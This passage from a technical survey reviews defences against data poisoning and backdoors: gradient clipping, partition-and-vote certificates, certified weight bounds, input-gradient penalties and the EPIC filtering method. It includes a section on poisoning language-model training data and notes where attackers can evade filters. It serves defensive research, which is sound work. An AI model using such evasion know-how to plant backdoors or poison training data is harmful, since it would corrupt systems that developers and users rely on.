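Clipping failed against a stronger attack designed to lower overall accuracy. With the same amount of poison, the ordinary classifier lost 17.8 per cent of its accuracy, and a classifier with a clipping limit of 2 lost 21.7 per cent. Hong and colleagues report better results against the feature-collision attack by Shafahi and colleagues. Private training prevented the intended error when the attacker had one poisoned image, and otherwise forced the attacker to use more images.

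The method can substantially reduce accuracy. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, tested it on CIFAR-10 against the gradient-matching attack from *Witches' Brew*. After 200 passes through the data, it cut the attack success rate from 45 to 2 per cent, but clean accuracy fell from 95.0 to 80.7 per cent. After 40 passes, clean accuracy was 70.3 per cent, compared with 92.5 per cent without the method. Clipping can't distinguish a poisoned example from an unusual clean one, so it probably slows the learning of rare but genuine features as well. Yang and colleagues also cite an attack that evades gradient shaping by using poison designed to counter it.

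### Gradient limits and activation limits

Gradient clipping limits how far one example can move the weights in a training step. It does not limit the trained network's activations, so a trigger the network has learned to recognise can still produce a very large activation. Clipping activations after training limits that response but does not undo the poison's effect on the weights.

A bounded activation function affects the network both during training and in use, but it only partly limits gradients. In the last layer, a weight's gradient can't exceed 1 if its input comes from a tanh unit. In earlier layers, the gradient also depends on the weights of later layers, which may be large. Gradient clipping caps the whole gradient, whatever the activation function. A developer who worries that ReLU lets one example change the weights too much could therefore keep ReLU and clip each example's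 gradient.

Clipping is less effective against a group of poisoned examples. With $C = 1$, 250 poisoned examples whose gradients all point in the same direction can still contribute a combined gradient of norm 250 over one pass through the data.

### Partition and vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA; Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one classifier on each part, and combines their predictions by vote. Any given poisoned example is therefore used to train only one of the classifiers.

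A hash function assigns each example to a part using only the example's own content. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide the sum by the number of parts and use the remainder to choose the part. Inserting or deleting an example therefore leaves all the others in the same parts. The training program also sorts each part and uses a fixed random seed, so the same data always produce the same classifier. As a result, inserting or deleting one example can change the vote of only one classifier.

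Suppose there are 250 classifiers, of which 141 vote "cat", 90 vote "dog" and 19 vote for other classes. The most damaging change turns a "cat" vote into a "dog" vote and narrows the gap by two. After 25 such changes, "cat" still leads by 116 to 115. A 26th could reverse the result. In general, if the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the certificate is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1-n_2-t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

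where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Here the result is 25 in either case. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion and an insertion, so the certificate covers only 12 altered examples.

The defender can calculate this after training on data that may already contain poison. If those data differ from the clean set by at most 25 insertions or deletions, training on the clean set would have given the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, because the certificate shows only that this amount of poison could not have changed it.

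It also covers backdoors if the defender counts the votes on the image with the trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not fool the classifiers when they are trained without poisoned data.

In practice, the certificates are often much smaller than 25. The last column of the table gives the largest attack for which at least half the test images have a correct, certified answer.

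| Dataset | Classifiers | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

The largest possible certificate is half the number of classifiers, and reaching it requires them all to agree. Adding classifiers raises this limit but leaves each one with less training data. With 250 classifiers, each trains on about 200 CIFAR-10 images, and their average accuracy is only 35 per cent.

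If the defender trusts the images but not the labels, every classifier can learn general visual features from all the images and use only its own share of the labels. With 250 classifiers on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy to 90.3 per cent, and the classifications of at least half the test images withstood 124 flipped labels. Most of the accuracy DPA loses on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to come from withholding images from each classifier.

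*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends DPA by using each example to train several classifiers, assigned in a fixed pattern, which can give stronger certificates. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a classifier needs $n$ clean examples to get an input right, a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate at most $N/n$ poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If this is true, DPA and its extension are already within a constant factor of the best possible result, provided that they use the most data-efficient classifiers.

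### Partitioning a language model's data

Under the conjecture, the tolerable amount of poison grows with the dataset. This would be valuable for language models, since Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to poison a model at every size they tested. But a certificate against 250 inserted documents needs at least 500 models. The largest model in that study was trained on 260 billion tokens, and splitting these among 500 models would leave each with 520 million. At the study's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with only 26 million parameters.

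The developer could train 500 larger models on the same small shares, but each would see too little text to perform well. Every answer would also require running all 500, and the models would have to vote on each token because there is no short list of classes to choose from. Changing even one token could change the rest of the answer, so a certificate for the whole answer would have to cover every vote.

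Partitioning only the fine-tuning data would take much less compute, because the models could share one pretrained starting point. But any poison in the pretraining data would then affect all the models, and the certificate would not cover it.

### Bounding the trained model

In an earlier paper, *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) considered a defender who filters out outliers and then trains a single classifier with a convex loss. They calculated an approximate upper limit on the loss that any attack could cause using examples the filter accepts. The calculation assumes that the loss on clean training data is close to the loss on test data, and that the filter does not remove clean examples the classifier needs.

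On two simple image tasks with 30 per cent poison, the upper limit on the error rate was 7 per cent for telling the digits 1 and 7 apart and 10 per cent for telling dogs from fish. Both limits were calculated for a filter that knew the true centre of each class. When the filter estimated the centres from poisoned data, an attack raised the error rate on the digits to 40 per cent. On film reviews, 3 per cent poison raised the error rate from 12 to 23 per cent. These limits apply to average performance, so they do little to limit the harm from a backdoor that leaves accuracy on clean data intact.

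Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, instead calculate a range for every weight in a neural network. All the ranges start at zero width because the starting weights are known. At each training step, the program finds the lowest and highest gradient that any permitted poison could produce, given all the weights still possible at that point. It then updates the ends of each range:

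$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L-\eta\,\Delta_U, \qquad \theta_U \leftarrow \theta_U-\eta\,\Delta_L$$

$\theta_L$ and $\theta_U$ are the lowest and highest possible values of a weight, and $\Delta_L$ and $\Delta_U$ are those of its gradient. Suppose a weight lies between 0.50 and 0.52, its gradient lies between −0.3 and 0.1, and the learning rate is 0.1. After one training step, the weight lies between 0.49 and 0.55. This range is three times as wide as before, and it affects the possible gradients in the next step.

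After training, the program calculates the range of each logit for a test input. If the lowest possible logit of one class exceeds the highest possible logits of all the others, no permitted attack can change the prediction. If the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, the training program must clip each example's gradient, because its size would otherwise have no limit.

The method needs only one model, and training typically takes less than twice as long as usual. The networks are small, though:

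- One experiment predicted household power use with a single hidden layer of 50 units.
- A classifier of retinal scans had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and a layer of 100 units. Only that last part underwent the fine-tuning that the certificate covered.
- A network that predicts steering angles had several convolutional layers, but again the researchers fine-tuned only the fully connected layers on potentially poisoned data.

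Each batch of retinal scans contained 6,000 images, 3,000 of which showed a condition absent from the pretraining data. The attacker could mislabel about 600 of these before the guaranteed accuracy fell to the network's accuracy before fine-tuning. This limit applies to each batch separately, so it holds even if the attacker poisons every batch.

The certificate for backdoors was much weaker. The guaranteed accuracy fell below 50 per cent when each input value could change by 0.009 during use, even without poisoned training data.

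The ranges become too wide because the calculation assumes the worst attack on every weight at once, even though no single set of poisoned examples could do this. They widen further in deeper networks, over longer training and in tasks with many classes. In a comparison on MNIST with flipped labels, Sosnin and colleagues never obtained a better certificate than DPA, which used 3,000 classifiers.

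Their formulas are for ReLU networks, so a certificate does not require a bounded activation function. A bound might still help, because the possible gradient of a weight depends on the largest possible activation that reaches it, and ReLU6 would cap that activation at 6.

### Penalising sensitivity to the input

A small trigger relies on steep changes in the network's score. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) analyses whether a defender can detect this steepness and what happens when training penalises it. It builds on *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025), which studies linear regression.

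The analysis uses kernel ridge regression, which scores an input by its similarity to each training example. Very wide networks behave like this under idealised conditions. One common measure of similarity is $e^{-r^2/2\ell^2}$, where $r$ is the distance between two inputs and $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity fades. Suppose the attacker inserts $m$ nearly identical poisoned examples with a label of 1. The score of a triggered input then rises by about

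$$\Delta f = e^{-r^2/2\ell^2}\,\frac{m}{n\lambda+m}$$

where $r$ is now the distance from the triggered input to the poisoned examples, $n$ is the size of the training set, and $\lambda$ is the strength of regularisation. If $n\lambda = 100$ and $r$ is close to zero, 10 poisoned examples raise the score by about 0.09, 100 raise it by 0.5, and 1,000 by 0.91. When $\lambda$ is fixed, the result depends on the poison fraction, $m/n$, as one would expect of a method that finds the exact minimum of the loss.

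The poison also leaves a trace in the input Hessian, which describes how the loss curves as the pixels change. (The Hessian in influence functions describes how it curves as the weights change.) One direction has unusually strong curvature, which Granziol calls a spike:

$$\text{spike} = \frac{r^2}{\ell^4}\,(\Delta f)^2$$

Doubling the poison's effect on the score quadruples the spike. In some experiments with image classifiers, the direction of strongest curvature showed the trigger when displayed as an image.

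The spike almost disappears when the triggered input is very close to the poisoned examples, because these examples create a peak in the score and the score is flat at the top of that peak. With $\ell = 1$ and $m = n\lambda$, the score change is 0.30 and the spike is 0.092 for a triggered input at a distance of 1. At a distance of 0.1, the score change rises to 0.50, but the spike falls to 0.0025. The formula includes only the curvature that comes from the slope of the score. This is exact when the score matches the label.

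Granziol found some evidence for this in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1 per cent poison. In the second-to-last layer, triggered images from the other nine classes had activations much closer to the target class's average than clean images did. As the poison fraction increased, the attack became effective before the trigger was visible in the Hessian. But in a deep network the spike also depends on how steeply those activations change with the pixels, so similar activations do not guarantee a small spike.

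To weaken the backdoor, Granziol adds a penalty to the average loss:

$$\mathbb{E}[L]+\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x L\|^2$$

The second term is large when small changes to the pixels change the loss sharply, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of this penalty. For kernel regression, Granziol proves that a stronger penalty makes the model fit its training data less closely.

Granziol also argues that the penalty acts like a larger $\ell$, which makes the poison harder to hide. But the formula for the spike suggests the opposite, because for a fixed distance, a larger $\ell$ makes the triggered input look more similar to the poison and shrinks the spike.

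In the experiments, the penalty worked best when combined with random cropping and flipping of the training images. Cropping and flipping alone had little effect. The table shows results at 2 per cent poison with cropping and flipping.

| Penalty strength $\kappa$ | Clean accuracy, 90 passes | Attack success rate, 90 passes | Clean accuracy, 450 passes | Attack success rate, 450 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
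| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

The strongest penalty nearly stopped the attack after 90 passes, though clean accuracy was 5.7 points lower than with the weakest penalty. But longer training made the attack effective again. After 450 passes, the strongest penalty gave almost the same result as the middle one did after 90. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim to have produced networks "immune to data poisoning". The published table doesn't name the dataset or include a network without the penalty, so the penalty's full effect on accuracy is unclear.

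### Dropping isolated examples during training

Yang and colleagues remove poisoned examples while the network is learning. They noticed that most of the images in a gradient-matching attack do nothing useful for the attacker. Of 500 poisoned images, only about 8 per cent were responsible for the error when they trained a network from scratch. (The share was around 90 per cent when they trained only the last layer, where matching the chosen image's gradient is easier.)

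These effective images had gradients unlike those of their labelled class and, after the first few passes, unlike each other's. They did not necessarily have a high loss, so discarding the examples that the network fits worst removed many clean images and missed much of the poison. Yang and colleagues' method, EPIC, looks for isolation instead:

1. Train normally for 10 to 30 passes.
2. For each class, choose a set of representative examples whose gradients are as close as possible to those of the whole class. Across all classes, these make up 10 to 30 per cent of the data.
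3. Assign every example to the representative with the most similar gradient.
4. Drop any representative that has no other example assigned to it.
5. Continue training, and repeat the selection every few passes.

The researchers compared this with two data filters on CIFAR-10, using 200 passes and the gradient-matching attack:

| Defence | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
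| None | 45% | 95.0% | 1 h 18 min |
| Spectral signatures | 10% | 93.0% | 3 h 22 min |
| Activation clustering | 11% | 90.9% | 2 h 33 min |
| EPIC, 10% representatives | 2.3% | 92.5% | 1 h 50 min |
| EPIC, 30% representatives | 0.7% | 87.1% | 1 h 28 min |

With 10 per cent of examples as representatives, EPIC stopped the attack about as well as differentially private training but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points instead of 14. When training changed only the last layer, EPIC reduced the success rate of another clean-label attack from 86 to 1 per cent with no loss of accuracy.

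An attacker could respond by making the effective examples resemble each other, as Koh and colleagues did to get past filters that look for isolated points. Yang and colleagues expect this to be difficult for gradient matching, because the examples would have to stay similar throughout training. They suggest choosing the starting images carefully might help the attacker.

This may happen automatically in a BadNets attack, since hundreds of images with the same patch and the same wrong label probably have similar gradients. Yang and colleagues ran only one backdoor test, using a different attack called Sleeper Agent (unrelated to the language model study), whose poisoned images do not show the trigger. EPIC reduced the attack's success rate from 78.5 to 11.6 per cent, while clean accuracy fell from 94.4 to 88.3 per cent.
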